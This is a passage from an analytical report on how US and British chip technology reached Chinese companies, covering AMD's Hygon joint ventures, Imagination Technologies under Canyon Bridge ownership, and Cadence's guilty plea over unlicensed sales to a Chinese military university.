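AMD owned 51% of HMC, but how much control it had is less clear. AMD told investors that it could not unilaterally direct the manufacturing, development or marketing of the ventures' products, so it did not consolidate either company in its accounts. O'Keeffe and Spegele describe AMD as controlling HMC. Both descriptions can be accurate, since a shareholder whose engineers can reject a design change may still be unable to decide what the company makes.

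### What AMD transferred

The main item was the design of the first-generation Zen core, which AMD used in its own Ryzen desktop and EPYC server processors from 2017. AMD also promised "certain engineering and technical support" while the ventures developed their products. This support is harder to value than the design, but it gave Chinese engineers a chance to learn how AMD turns a core into a working server chip.

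AMD changed how it described the technology to suit its audience. In April 2016 it told investors that it had licensed "high-performance microprocessor technologies", according to a transcript on Statementdog, and it repeated the phrase in its summary of that year. In June 2019, under criticism, it stressed that the technology performed less well than other processors on the market. Both statements can be true, because a design can be fast by general standards and still slower than the best available.

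An AMD spokesperson told CRN that the company had licensed only one generation of core, and had protected it so that there was no practical way to reverse-engineer it or develop later generations from it. The contract also limited the chips to certain markets and excluded military uses, according to CRN's *AMD Disputes WSJ Story Claiming Chinese Joint Ventures Sidestepped U.S. Regulations*. The ban on military use was always going to be hard to police. As late as December 2016, Sugon's website described contributing to China's defence and security as the company's fundamental mission.

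### Tests of the Dhyana chips

Production of the first processors, called Dhyana, began in 2018. Feldman (2018), in *China Begins Domestic Production of AMD Server CPUs*, reported the view that they were essentially AMD's EPYC with a different vendor name and family number stored inside. "Domestic production" was an overstatement, because GlobalFoundries made the silicon and only the packaging took place in China.

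Cutress and Wilson published the first full independent review of Hygon's processors in February 2020. They tested an 8-core desktop system and a server with two 32-core processors, and found that the basic structure matched AMD's. The caches (small, fast memories next to each core) and the tables that translate memory addresses had the same sizes and layout.

They also found that Dhyana replaced the Western encryption standards that protect virtual machines on EPYC with three Chinese ones, SM2, SM3 and SM4, and could no longer speed up the common AES cipher in hardware. Whole-number calculations ran about as fast as on EPYC, but many other operations ran at half the rate. For example, some additions and subtractions fell from two per clock cycle to one. Division and square roots were also slower.

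In benchmarks, the 8-core chip performed between AMD's 6-core Ryzen 5 1600X and an 8-core Ryzen from the same generation. The server did much worse, often falling behind a single 8-core desktop processor, although it did well in one rendering program that relies on integer arithmetic.

The server results probably understate the performance Hygon's customers got. The machines seem to have been engineering samples from a dissolved US subsidiary of Hygon or Sugon, and the testers could use only four of the eight memory channels on each server processor. AVX, a set of instructions for processing many numbers at once, was present but switched off, and the testers suspected a firmware bug.

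Cutress and Wilson think AMD had to slow some instructions down to get US government approval for the export. This is a guess, since AMD would not discuss the changes. They also concluded that the chip produced lower-quality random numbers, which would weaken encryption, but they inferred this from the generator's speed. Testing the numbers would provide much better evidence.

### The officials' objections and AMD's reply

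O'Keeffe and Spegele drew on company and government filings and on interviews with more than a dozen current and former officials, along with lawyers and chip executives. Shortly before AMD announced the deal, they report, Pentagon officials learned of a presentation in China in which the partners promoted the deal as a way to make the country a leader in processors. The officials looked for ways to undo the deal and repeatedly pressed AMD to submit it to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), the Treasury-led body that reviews foreign purchases of American businesses.

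AMD refused, arguing that CFIUS had no authority over this kind of joint venture, and the Treasury eventually agreed. The committee can review a deal that gives a foreign party control of a US business. AMD had formed new companies in China and licensed technology to them, without selling THATIC any part of its American business.

The Commerce Department was making its own enquiries, and in June 2017 it sent AMD an "is informed" letter, a notice that BIS normally uses to impose a licence requirement on one company. O'Keeffe and Spegele describe this one as a warning that officials suspected the deal violated export controls. AMD replied that it was complying with all the rules. A bill introduced that November would have given CFIUS power over joint ventures abroad, but Congress dropped that provision in 2018 after companies objected. The Pentagon itself then took the rare step of referring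 the deal to CFIUS.

AMD's general counsel, Harry Wolin, published a reply the day the article appeared. In the text reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *AMD Fires Back at China Chip Accusations in Strongly Worded Statement*, he said AMD began briefing the Defense and Commerce departments and other agencies in 2015, before it entered the ventures, and received "no objections whatsoever" to the ventures or the transfer. He also said the Commerce Department had told AMD beforehand that the technology was not restricted. The *Journal* stood by its story.

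Fortune (2019) summarised AMD as saying the Commerce Department had approved the technology for sharing. Wolin claimed only that the technology was unrestricted, in which case it needed no licence and the department would have had nothing to approve.

AMD and its critics disagree less about whether the transfer was legal than their tone suggests. O'Keeffe and Spegele report that AMD needed no export licence because it had removed the parts of the design that would have required one, such as encryption. That supports AMD's claim to have followed the rules. One of their sources, the retired general Robert Spalding, who had worked on the National Security Council, accused AMD of using the letter of the law to violate its spirit, which comes close to conceding that the transfer was legal.

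The accounts still conflict on whether anyone objected. If Pentagon officials repeatedly asked AMD to submit the deal for a security review, AMD's claim of "no objections whatsoever" is true only on a narrow reading, perhaps one limited to formal objections before the signing. Readers cannot settle the point because the published record does not include the Commerce Department's assurance or its 2017 letter. That AMD broke export law remains a reported suspicion, and neither the article nor the 2019 listing alleges a specific violation by the company.

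Some people in the industry thought the dispute was exaggerated. TechNode's *Did AMD really give away keys to the kingdom* (2019) argued that such deals were common and that this one did little to reduce China's dependence on American chips. It also argued that a few companies had presented imports as a Chinese breakthrough and that American officials had believed them. Dhyana chips were made outside China, which supports that argument, though a country can learn a good deal about chip design while depending on a foreign foundry.

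### What the 2019 listing stopped

BIS announced the listing on 21 June 2019. It named five organisations: Sugon, THATIC (under the name Higon), the two joint ventures and a computing institute in Wuxi owned by the Chinese military.

BIS gave different reasons for listing different companies. It found that Sugon was acting against US interests, citing its work on exascale supercomputers, which perform a billion billion calculations per second, and its public statements about military customers. For THATIC and the two ventures, BIS found only a significant risk of such activity, based on Sugon's ownership of THATIC and THATIC's shares in the ventures. BIS therefore added HMC to the Entity List because of its minority shareholder, although an American company owned the majority. A 50% ownership test would have covered only Hygon.

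The law firm Baker McKenzie noted that the usual licence requirement, with a presumption of refusal, now applied to both American and foreign suppliers. AMD stopped giving the ventures technical help. GlobalFoundries made first-generation Zen chips in New York State, so HMC also lost its source of chips.

The listing ruled out a licence for AMD's next design, Zen 2, but Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, had told Tom's Hardware weeks earlier that the company was not licensing any further designs to the venture. The listing also cost AMD little money. AMD had already booked $60 million from the licence by March 2019, and it booked no more for the rest of the year.

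AMD's other Chinese partnership, with Tongfu, continued. AMD owned 15% of the partnership's two packaging plants, in Suzhou and Penang, and bought $660 million of services from them in 2019, up from $574 million in 2018. AMD was the customer in that partnership and did not have to hand over any processor designs.

BIS could not take back the technology the ventures had already received. They still had the Zen design and the right to use it, and their engineers had worked with AMD's for three years. Sugon had already used the chips to build a supercomputer that experts told O'Keeffe and Spegele might prove to be the world's fastest. The listing also did not make AMD give up its shares. In its annual report filed in 2021, AMD still referred to its equity in both ventures and to the royalties it expected from their products.

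AMD may still be receiving royalties from the ventures, which the Entity List does not forbid. Its accounts show a "licensing gain" of $34 million in 2023, $48 million in 2024 and $67 million in 2025, according to edgar.tools' *Segment Reporting*. AMD used the same heading for its income from the 2016 licence, so the ventures are a plausible source, but the table does not name the payer.

### Hygon without AMD

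The project survived the listing, which Cutress and Wilson thought had ended it. THATIC, renamed Hygon Information Technology, sold shares on the Shanghai stock exchange in August 2022, with Sugon as its largest shareholder at just under 28%. It has since sold several more generations of server processors. Hygon told investors in its prospectus that it had started from AMD's licensed technology and developed the later generations itself.

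That claim is hard to reconcile with AMD's assurance in 2019 that nobody could practically extend the design from one generation to the next. Hygon released successors without AMD's help, but it is unclear how much they differ from the original. A company can make a faster server chip by adding cores, supporting newer memory and moving to a better manufacturing process, all while keeping an old core almost unchanged. Redesigning the core is much harder and would show that Hygon's engineers had mastered the technology they received. Repeating measurements like those of Cutress and Wilson on the newer chips would help show whether Hygon did this.

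Sun Ninghui, who headed the computing institute of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, had described the second outcome as the aim. He compared Sugon's chip strategy to China's experience with high-speed trains, where the country brought in foreign technology, absorbed it and improved on it.

Hygon's AI accelerators, which it calls deep computing units (DCUs), are a separate product line, and their origin is less clear. They work with ROCm, AMD's software for running calculations on graphics processors, but this is weak evidence that AMD supplied the design through the joint ventures. ROCm is open source, so any chip designer can build hardware that supports it. AMD's public statements about the licence refer to a processor core, and the second agreement, from 2017, is described too vaguely to show whether it covered accelerators.

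The 2019 listing had allowed a foundry outside the United States to make Hygon's chips, provided they contained little American content. BIS largely ended this option in October 2022 by applying a stricter foreign direct product rule to 28 listed organisations, including Hygon, HMC and Sugon.

In May 2025, Sugon and Hygon announced that Hygon would absorb Sugon through a share swap, but they abandoned the plan that December.

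### What economists have found about joint ventures

One company's history cannot show what it would have achieved without a foreign partner, so economists have compared many firms. In *International Joint Ventures and Internal vs. External Technology Transfer* (2018), Jiang, Keller, Qiu and Ridley used administrative data on all international joint ventures in China from 1998 to 2007, roughly a quarter of the world's total. They studied the Chinese parent companies separately from the ventures and compared those parents with firms that had no such tie. They also studied the effects on other firms in industries where joint ventures were common.

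Foreign investors tended to choose Chinese partners that were larger, more productive and more likely to receive subsidies than other firms. Such companies might have outperformed others even without a joint venture, which complicates the comparison. The four economists still found substantial technology transfer to both the venture and its Chinese parent. Other Chinese firms in the same industry also gained on balance, despite facing a stronger competitor. They benefited perhaps twice as much from joint ventures as from wholly foreign-owned investments. The gains were greatest for firms that did a lot of research, and were larger when the foreign partner was American than when it came from Japan, Hong Kong, Macau or Taiwan.

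On these findings, AMD's venture looks like a favourable case for the Chinese side, because the partner was large and state-backed, the foreign company was American and the industry is research-intensive. But the results are averages across Chinese industry, most of it far less specialised than processor design, and the data end almost a decade before AMD signed. A rise in average productivity is also weak evidence of whether one company can design a competitive processor core. In addition, AMD withheld the RTL from Hygon, kept a say over changes and had to stop helping after three years, whereas an ordinary venture can train its staff for decades.

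*Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillover, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Bai, Barwick, Cao and Li, 2020) addresses more directly how knowledge travels. It examines Chinese carmakers at a time when foreign firms needed a local partner to manufacture in China. It uses detailed ratings of vehicle quality to test whether a Chinese company's own models were strong in the same respects as those of its joint venture. For instance, if the foreign partner was known for good engines, the Chinese partner's engines might also have become unusually good.

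Researchers found this pattern, so the ownership tie helped the Chinese partner learn. But most of the improvement in Chinese cars came through other channels. Shared parts suppliers and workers who changed employers were important, and neither depended on ownership.

Chip design companies share fewer physical parts than carmakers do, but their engineers change jobs just as easily. If the same holds for chip design, the Entity List can restrict only some of the knowledge transfer from a joint venture. It can stop AMD's engineers from helping Hygon, but it does little to restrict someone who learned processor design at Hygon and then joins another Chinese company.

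## Imagination Technologies under Chinese state-backed ownership

Imagination Technologies designs graphics processors in Kings Langley, Hertfordshire, and licenses them to companies that build them into their own chips. Apple used its designs in the iPhone for more than a decade. In April 2017 Apple said it would stop, and Imagination's shares fell by 70%. That autumn Canyon Bridge, a private equity firm then based in California and financed by the Chinese state, bought the company for £550 million.

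AMD licensed one processor core to its Chinese ventures and withheld the source code, but the owner of a whole design firm can in principle decide what the firm licenses, to whom and on what terms. Critics say Imagination's Chinese backers used their ownership to pass its expertise to Chinese chip designers, which Imagination denies.

### The purchase and the assurances

A week before the deal, President Trump barred Canyon Bridge from buying the American chip company Lattice for $1.3 billion. TRT World's *China-backed fund shunned by Trump to buy British chip maker* reports that the Imagination purchase depended on the sale of MIPS, an American processor designer that Imagination bought in 2013. If Imagination had kept MIPS, the deal would have needed a review by CFIUS, the committee that rejected the Lattice purchase. Imagination sold MIPS to another investment firm for $65 million.

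The British government had fewer powers to stop such a sale than it has now, and it let the deal go ahead. The Foreign Affairs Committee's *The FCO's role in blocking foreign asset stripping in the UK* (2020) records a hearing at which Ray Bingham, a co-founder of Canyon Bridge, described the assurances he had given in 2017 that the firm would keep Imagination's headquarters and workforce in Britain, and keep Britain as the driving force behind the technology. An MP asked whether he would turn these promises into a legal undertaking, and Bingham said only that it was something "we could consider". As he described them, the promises did not limit which customers Imagination could license to or how much it could teach them.

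Canyon Bridge's partners ran the fund that bought Imagination but held only 1% of the fund. The other 99% belonged to Yitai Capital, a Hong Kong company described in Imagination's takeover documents as a Chinese state-owned enterprise. Yitai's parent was an investment company whose largest shareholder, with 35.29%, was China Reform, a state investor that reports to China's State Council. Bingham told MPs that China Reform had provided 99% of the money, but Imagination later corrected him in writing.

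China Reform's indirect share of the fund was therefore about 35%, so Imagination would not count as its company under a 50% ownership test. Bingham said the Chinese investors were limited partners, with no say in how Imagination was governed or who managed it.

Ron Black, Imagination's chief executive from the start of 2019, thinks the fund's structure made influence unavoidable. A private equity fund normally has many investors and holdings, so its managers don't depend too much on any one investor. This fund had one investor, and Imagination made up about 95% of the value of Canyon Bridge's holdings. In May 2026 Black told the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee that the Chinese side would stop paying the partners' management fees when it wanted something changed, according to the transcript in Beyond the Vote's *Committee oral evidence* (2026). The claim about the fees is Black's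 own, but the fund's reliance on one investor and the share of its value in Imagination are on record.

### What a chip designer sells

Imagination's basic product is a finished graphics processor design, delivered as a package of files, which the customer connects to the rest of its chip. The customer can usually choose from a range of sizes but cannot easily change how the processor works. To get a much better processor, it has to buy the next design.

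An architecture licence lets the customer make changes. It usually covers the instruction set (the commands a processor can carry out) and the right to design new processors that use it. Some contracts also include the source code of an existing design. The customer can then add calculating units or new circuits for AI, but its engineers must work out for themselves why the original designers made their choices. They might see from the code that a queue holds 32 instructions, but not that the designers also tried 16 and 64, or what went wrong.

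In a know-how programme, the designer's engineers explain those choices to the customer's engineers. They may also teach them to predict a processor's speed before it exists, find errors in the design and write the software that runs on it. A finished block is enough for one generation of chips, but engineers who have learned the method can design later generations without help. This transfer is also harder to reverse. A designer can end a licence and demand that the customer stop using its files, but the customer's engineers will keep the knowledge.

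Black told the Foreign Affairs Committee in 2020 how an ordinary licence can turn into a technology transfer. A customer buys a licence, then pays for help with the source code under a separate deal. A third deal covers training. Later, some of the designer's key engineers join the customer. Each step can look harmless, so Black argued that managers have to consider what the customer is trying to achieve. He was describing the licensing business in general, because his contract prevented him from discussing Imagination.

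### The dispute over board seats

According to Bingham, China Reform began asking for a closer role in the autumn of 2019. It proposed four new directors, three of them from its own group, and argued that they could help Imagination grow in China. The board then consisted of Canyon Bridge's three partners.

Black and several other senior managers, including chief technical officer John Rayfield, resigned in April 2020. Rayfield told MPs he resigned because he believed that with those directors Imagination would struggle to sell its designs in the United States, and that it could not succeed without that market.

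Canyon Bridge dropped the nominations after the culture secretary, Oliver Dowden, intervened. ITPro's *GCHQ and NCSC alerted over Imagination Technologies Chinese takeover* reports that the chairs of four parliamentary committees asked the prime minister to have GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, assess the security implications of any change to the board.

Bingham told MPs that the withdrawal of the nominations proved the partners were "fully in charge" and independent of China Reform. That is hard to accept as proof, because he also said China Reform had "strongly encouraged" the nominations, and they were dropped only after managers had resigned and ministers had objected. Outside pressure could stop China Reform, but it is unclear what the partners would have done without that pressure.

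### What the tribunal found

Black withdrew his resignation, but the directors dismissed him on 10 April 2020. He took the company and the three directors to an employment tribunal, which ruled in his favour in December 2024. According to *Tech Biz Unfairly Fired CEO For Whistleblowing On China Deal* (Lennox, 2024), his disclosures concerned the risks of moving Imagination's headquarters to China in return for investment.

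When it set Black's compensation, the tribunal restated its main findings in the Employment Tribunals' *Dr Ron Black v Imagination Technologies Group Limited and Others Reasons* (2026). It found that the company had dismissed him primarily for making protected disclosures, the legal term for whistleblowing, and secondarily for his conduct on 6 April, when he coordinated the managers' resignations and brought the company bad publicity. The tribunal held him 20% responsible for his dismissal and thought he would have left within six months in any case. It found that the company had followed no disciplinary procedure. The Employment Tribunals' *Dr Ron Black v Imagination Technologies Group Limited others 3307544.2020 Remedy Judgment* (2026) awarded him $1,997,257.

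The tribunal concluded that Bingham, who had been willing to keep Black, joined the other two directors in dismissing him to keep the board united and "due to pressure from China Reform". Less than a month after the dismissal, Bingham told MPs that he knew of no case in which the Chinese investors had intervened in management or board decisions. The tribunal's conclusion is hard to reconcile with that statement or with the idea that China Reform was a passive investor.

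The reasons for the award include no finding that Imagination transferred technology to China. The case did not depend on one, because British law protects whistleblowers who reasonably believe what they report, even if they turn out to be wrong.

Black's most serious allegation is about a 2019 meeting in Beijing. The BBC's *China's investment spree in UK gave it access to military-grade technology* reports his claim that China Reform asked him to work for it directly and oversee the wholesale transfer of Imagination's technology and expertise to China. Black says its representative wanted him to move the knowledge "from the heads of the British engineers to the Chinese engineers" and then lay off the British engineers. He says he refused. China Reform has not commented on the allegation.

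If Black's account is accurate, it is strong evidence of what China Reform wanted in 2019, but it does not show that a transfer took place, since Black says he turned the request down. Bingham also told MPs that Imagination began building up its engineering and customer support in China under Black's leadership, although its core research was not being done there.

The case documents might reveal more, but most remain closed. UK-China Transparency, a British research group, asked the tribunal for copies of specific documents. The judge refused in April 2026 and again in May, in the Employment Tribunals' *Dr Ron Black v Imagination Technologies Group Limited Others 3307544.2020 Reconsideration Judgment* (2026). She ruled that the group wanted the documents for its research on the Chinese government, which goes beyond what the principle of open justice requires.

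### Licences to Chinese graphics-chip designers

Tom's Hardware's *Chinese GPU designers received key technologies from British company Imagination Technology* summarises an earlier UK-China Transparency report on Imagination's customers. The report claims that Imagination supplied critical graphics technology to Chinese companies, and that the Chinese government, military and secret services could use the results. Of the three companies named, Innosilicon has acknowledged using Imagination's technology, while Moore Threads and Biren say their designs are their own.

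Two insiders told the Guardian that Imagination's licensing deals with Moore Threads and Biren were unusually comprehensive and included "knowledge transfer programmes", according to Computing's *UK chip designer denies accusations of AI technology transfers to China*. Jon Peddie Research's *Is Imagination Technologies China's backdoor to AI tech?* also describes licences that came with technology transfer arrangements and training. If these accounts are accurate, the two companies bought much more than finished design blocks. Imagination denies that its deals transferred high-end AI chip technology to them.

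Moore Threads' history supports the claim that it used Imagination's designs. The company was founded in October 2020 and said it had developed its first graphics processor within 300 days, or by about August 2021. That is very little time to design a modern graphics processor from nothing, but it is much more realistic for a company that starts with a licensed design. Moore Threads described its technology as "original and independent", but The Information, a US technology news site, reported that key pieces of the design came from Imagination. The speed is only weak evidence that Imagination trained Moore Threads' engineers, because buying a finished design block could also explain it.

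There is little published evidence of when the deals were made. UnHerd, a British opinion site, cites testimony uncovered by UK-China Transparency that dates the "knowledge-sharing agreements" to 2020 and 2021. Computing puts the licences before October 2023, when the US government added Moore Threads and Biren to the Entity List. Jon Peddie Research suggests that Imagination may have helped Chinese companies "despite US export restrictions". If UnHerd's dates are right, this suggestion is misleading, because the deals came at least nine months before the first US controls on advanced AI chips and about two years before the listings.

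These dates also affect how much weight to give the earlier denials. In May 2020 Bingham told MPs that Imagination had transferred no technology to secure access to the Chinese market. Sir Hossein Yassaie, a former chief executive who was critical of the board dispute, agreed that there had probably been no transfer up to then. Both may have been right, since the disputed agreements may have come later.

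The BBC states as fact that Imagination's technology went to China after Black left, but does not identify the designs or the recipients. Imagination told the BBC that its technology is not used in military products and that it "has always complied with applicable export and trade compliance laws". According to Firstpost, an Indian news site, Imagination also says it has ended its licences with the two listed companies. Ending the licences should stop further deliveries and support, but the customers' engineers would keep whatever they had already learned.

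### Whether any control applied

Imagination may well have followed export law, as it claims, and the critics' main allegation could also be true, because the rules left so much uncovered.

Britain requires a licence to export certain listed technology. Bingham told MPs in 2020 that Imagination licensed its technology for consumer products such as phones, tablets and games, and that with "one very small exception" these deals had not been subject to export control. His answer came before most of the period in dispute, and a processor meant for AI computing could raise different export-control questions from one for a phone. No public document shows whether Imagination sought a British export licence for its deals with Moore Threads or Biren.

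Training is even harder to control. According to Beyond the Vote's summary, Aline Doussin, a trade lawyer who gave evidence alongside Black in May 2026, said British rules differ markedly from the US deemed-export rule. A company may therefore be able to teach visiting Chinese engineers in Hertfordshire without government review, even when the same course in California would need a licence.

The United States had little power over Imagination in 2020 and 2021. The sale of MIPS had kept CFIUS from reviewing the takeover. American design software can bring a foreign chip design under US jurisdiction, but the rules that would have restricted AI chips on that basis did not yet exist, and neither customer was on the Entity List. Both were added in October 2023, so a new delivery to either company could now require a US licence, depending on what Imagination sends and whether it used American software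 to create it. The listings also make it much harder for the two companies to have advanced chips manufactured abroad, whoever designed them.

Britain's National Security and Investment Act, which took effect in January 2022, lets ministers review deals and block them or impose conditions. In November 2022 the government used the act against the takeover of the Newport Wafer Fab chip factory by Chinese-owned Nexperia. The act applies only to deals completed on or after 12 November 2020, so ministers cannot use it to undo the purchase of Imagination.

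The act might still have applied to some of the licences. It covers companies and also assets such as designs and technical know-how, and licensing those assets to a customer can qualify. A licence signed in 2021 would fall within the period. Nobody has reported that ministers reviewed any of these licences.

Doussin told MPs that the government attaches conditions to about 4% or 5% of the deals it clears, compared with almost 50% in France. The difference may reflect lighter scrutiny, or companies may notify the government of a larger number of harmless deals in Britain, where they filed over 1,000 notifications in a year. Black thinks the new rules are good but doubts that anyone enforces them. He says he warned two MPs and GCHQ before he resigned and that none of them acted.

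### Imagination in late 2026

Canyon Bridge still owns Imagination. It tried to sell the company but withdrew in summer 2025, blaming poor market conditions, according to Ingham (2026), in *Imagination Technologies warns of 'material uncertainty' over future*. Imagination says no sale is under active consideration.

Imagination's revenue fell by almost 40% in 2025, to $65.1 million, mainly because it lost a long-standing customer thought to be Apple. In its accounts, the company warned of "material uncertainty" over its future because it did not have enough cash to meet the conditions of a loan from the American investment firm Fortress. Imagination says trading has since improved and it has signed an important long-term deal in consumer devices.

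About 31% of Imagination's revenue comes from the United States and 18% from China, and the Chinese share was worth nearly $12 million on the 2025 figures. Canyon Bridge, its Chinese-backed owner, has put in $37 million so far in 2026, about three times that Chinese revenue, so Imagination currently depends more on its owner than on its Chinese customers.

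## Cadence's sales to a Chinese military university under another name

Cadence Design Systems, an American maker of chip-design tools, has admitted that it broke US export law, whereas Imagination denies the main charge against it. In July 2025 Cadence agreed to plead guilty over five years of unlicensed sales to a Chinese military university. The Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025) includes a statement of facts that Cadence accepts as true.

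The customer was the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) in Changsha, which reports to China's Central Military Commission. BIS added it to the Entity List on 18 February 2015. The Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay Over $140 Million* says this was because the university had used American components in supercomputers believed to support simulations of nuclear explosions. Cadence's records listed the customer as Central South CAD Center, or CSCC. When Cadence dropped CSCC in 2020, it let Phytium, a chip designer with close ties to the university, take over the contracts.

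### What the university received

The most expensive mistakes in chip design are those found after the foundry has made the chip, because correcting them takes new masks and months of work. EDA software lets engineers simulate a design first, but simulating a whole processor in software is very slow. An emulator is a large machine that engineers configure to behave like the unfinished chip, and it runs fast enough to start an operating system and run real programs. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) identifies the equipment that Cadence lent to CSCC as emulation hardware.

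Cadence also licenses finished design blocks. Its 2025 results list blocks that connect a processor to high-bandwidth memory and to other chips. A team that licenses these can concentrate on the processor. The court papers do not identify the blocks that went to the university.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* sets out 56 unlicensed exports.

| What CSCC received | Transactions | Value | First and last dates |
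|---|---|---|---|
| EDA hardware, sold | 10 | $21,961,775 | December 2016 – June 2020 |
| EDA software | 17 | $2,625,845 | December 2016 – June 2020 |
| Licensed design blocks | 7 | $10,790,751 | September 2015 – June 2020 |
| EDA hardware and related software, on loan | 22 | $9,926,946 | April 2018 – September 2020 |
| Total | 56 | $45,305,317 | |

Cadence admitted to at least 56 exports. The Department of Justice's summary page, *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025), gives "at least 59" without explaining the difference.

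None of these products was especially restricted. BIS controlled most of them only for anti-terrorism reasons, one of its lightest controls, and an ordinary Chinese company could usually buy them without a licence. The sales were illegal because of who the customer was, so it mattered whose name was on the account.

A supplier can refuse to issue new licence keys and take back the machines it has lent, but the customer keeps any design it has already finished with them. Cadence's staff also helped the university directly. In a 2019 review of the account, the Chinese subsidiary's sales team planned "Backend Strong Support on 7nm project", which probably meant help with the physical layout of an advanced chip. Neither the plea agreement nor the BIS order identifies the chips the university designed with Cadence's tools.

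### What local staff knew and wrote

CSCC had been a customer since 2002, so the name was not invented to get around the 2015 listing. Cadence's database recorded CSCC's address as 54 Beiya Road, which does not exist, but there is a 54 Deya Road on the university's campus.

Cadence sold to CSCC through a wholly owned Shanghai subsidiary, Cadence China. According to the Department of Justice, Cadence's export control officer emailed staff at Cadence and Cadence China on the day of the listing to say that sales to the university would now need licences. Three months later, the head of sales in China told colleagues to call the customer CSCC in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, because "the subject [was] too sensitive". In January 2016, the salesperson who handled the account told a professor that future projects could use CSCC's name or any other, and the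 professor preferred to keep CSCC.

The false name did little to hide the university's identity. Staff sent software licence keys to university email addresses, and agreements from 2017 and 2018 named the university as a party. When a conference invitation to a university address bounced, a regional vice president wrote that his "invitation to CSCC is rejected". One technician called the site housing Cadence's machines a "military based campus". In October 2019 a sales director had a colleague recall a weekly email and resend it without its reference to the People's Liberation Army.

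Commissions gave the salesperson a strong reason to keep quiet. In 2020, commissions potentially linked to CSCC made up almost half of the salesperson's pay. For three more senior employees, the share was below 1.5%, so commissions explain their conduct less well.

### What managers outside China knew

Some local employees hid the connection from Cadence's compliance staff, but clues still reached managers elsewhere. The Bureau of Industry and Security found that in August 2016 the vice president for Asia Pacific complained to a senior colleague that a late-payment dispute was costing Cadence business, and described CSCC as the "fabless maker for the China TianHe supercomputer". The university was on the Entity List because of the Tianhe supercomputers. More than $43 million in sales followed. When he made the same point in 2017, a senior vice president replied, "Cool. We can meet their needs.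 Let's sign them up."

Anyone who knew why BIS had listed the university had good reason to ask who CSCC was, although a manager could have read those emails and thought CSCC was an independent contractor.

In January 2019 Cadence asked CSCC for a letter confirming that no prohibited user was involved, but such a letter is weak evidence from a customer that is hiding its identity. In April 2020 a credit manager in Cadence's finance department reported that "there is literally nothing about them in English", and a colleague had found nothing in Chinese either. A finance vice president suggested relying on CSCC's payment history, and Cadence China exported another $15.6 million of products to CSCC.

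Until 2019 Cadence had one export control officer. In mid-2020 new US rules on military customers prompted a wider review of its Chinese accounts. Compliance staff found no public record of CSCC, but Cadence's own files contained university email addresses and showed machines installed on the campus. Cadence closed the account on about 10 September 2020. Unlike TSMC, which had relied heavily on what Sophgo declared about its orders, Cadence had technicians who had worked at CSCC's site for years.

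### The transfer to Phytium

Phytium, a fabless chip designer, has publicly confirmed supplying processors for the Tianhe supercomputers. It was legally separate from the university and was not on the Entity List in 2020. But at least one university professor also used a Phytium email address, and a 2019 agreement placed Phytium's Changsha branch on the university's campus. People with Phytium email addresses had downloaded much of the software and technology that Cadence sold to CSCC.

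Many university laboratories work this closely with a company to turn research into products. Here, the arrangement made tools supplied to a listed university available to an unlisted company. The BIS order cites a *Washington Post* report that Phytium used American EDA tools to design chips for a military supercomputer that models hypersonic flight. The order does not specify whether Cadence supplied the tools.

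In early October 2020 the head of CSCC complained to a Cadence executive about the closed account and wrote that CSCC "is effectively Feiteng", using Phytium's Chinese name. Cadence then agreed to move the contracts to Phytium. It first confirmed that Phytium was a real company and obtained a signed assurance that nobody from a listed organisation would use the products. Cadence's deputy general counsel wrote of CSCC and Phytium that "we also know they are related with respect to all these transactions".

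Cadence signed over the design blocks on 9 November and the software on 2 December, and completed both transfers by 1 February 2021. Phytium did not have to pay for them. A Cadence manager preparing an audit described the two as "the same customer" and sent the paperwork for both to one professor.

The transfer was illegal even though Phytium was not listed. A US rule called General Prohibition Ten forbids transferring or servicing an item while knowing that it was previously exported illegally. Cadence had checked whether Phytium was an acceptable customer, but the rule would have barred the transfer to any customer because the products had reached CSCC illegally.

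BIS subpoenaed Cadence's records in February 2021. Cadence stopped dealing with Phytium on 31 March after an internal review, before it had transferred any hardware. BIS added Phytium to the Entity List on 8 April.

The university got Cadence's products through three ties: Cadence's tie to its Chinese subsidiary, and the university's ties to its alias, CSCC, and to Phytium. It could buy American products from the subsidiary's local staff, some of whom hid its identity. A simple search of the Entity List would not have caught the alias, but the alias worked only while those staff kept what they knew from the people in charge of licences. When the alias failed, sales could go through Phytium, which had a real address and a clean record. Screening by ownership would probably have missed both CSCC and Phytium, since CSCC was only a name and the court papers do not report that the university owned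 any of Phytium.

### The penalties

Cadence agreed to plead guilty to one count of conspiracy to violate export controls. The law allowed a fine of $90.6 million, twice the gain from the offence. Prosecutors reduced this by 20% to $72,488,508 and added forfeiture of $45,305,317, the full value of the exports.

BIS set a separate civil penalty of $95,312,000 for 61 violations. These were the 56 exports, the completed and attempted transfers to Phytium, and software downloads by Huawei, SMIC and the Russian chipmaker Mikron, which were also listed. Cadence had ended its dealings with those three companies, but gaps in its systems let them keep downloading software, most of which was unusable without a licence key.

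These sums come to $213 million, but each agency credited payments made to the other. Cadence therefore owed $140.6 million in all, consisting of $47,656,000 to each agency and the forfeiture. The total is about three times the value of the exports. Applied Materials later paid twice the value of its sales, and Bosch paid half. Export Compliance Daily's *Cadence Pleads Guilty, Fined for Illegal Chip Design Tech Exports to China* (2025) ranks the BIS penalty among the agency's largest since it fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million in 2023.

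Cadence received the 20% reduction for cooperating and improving its compliance programme. It did not get full credit because it had not taken the initiative to obtain some employees' messages and arrange some interviews in China. It also got no credit for coming forward, because it had not reported the violations to prosecutors voluntarily and in time. It had known about CSCC for about five months when the subpoena arrived.

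The Korea Herald's *Cadence to plead guilty, pay $140m to US for China sales*, a Reuters story, reports that Cadence was "pleased" to settle. Free Malaysia Today's *Cadence to plead guilty and pay US$140mil to US for China sales* (2025) reports that the university and Phytium did not immediately respond to requests for comment.

### Ten years from the first sale to the plea

The plea agreement came almost ten years after the first unlicensed export and more than four years after the subpoena. The government was also slow to warn other suppliers. BIS told Cadence in November 2021 that CSCC might be a front for the university, but did not add the name to the Entity List until June 2022. Until then, a company searching the list for "CSCC" would have found nothing. In his October 2020 complaint, the head of CSCC named other American companies that he said were still selling to it. The statement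 of facts does not identify them or say whether they had licences.

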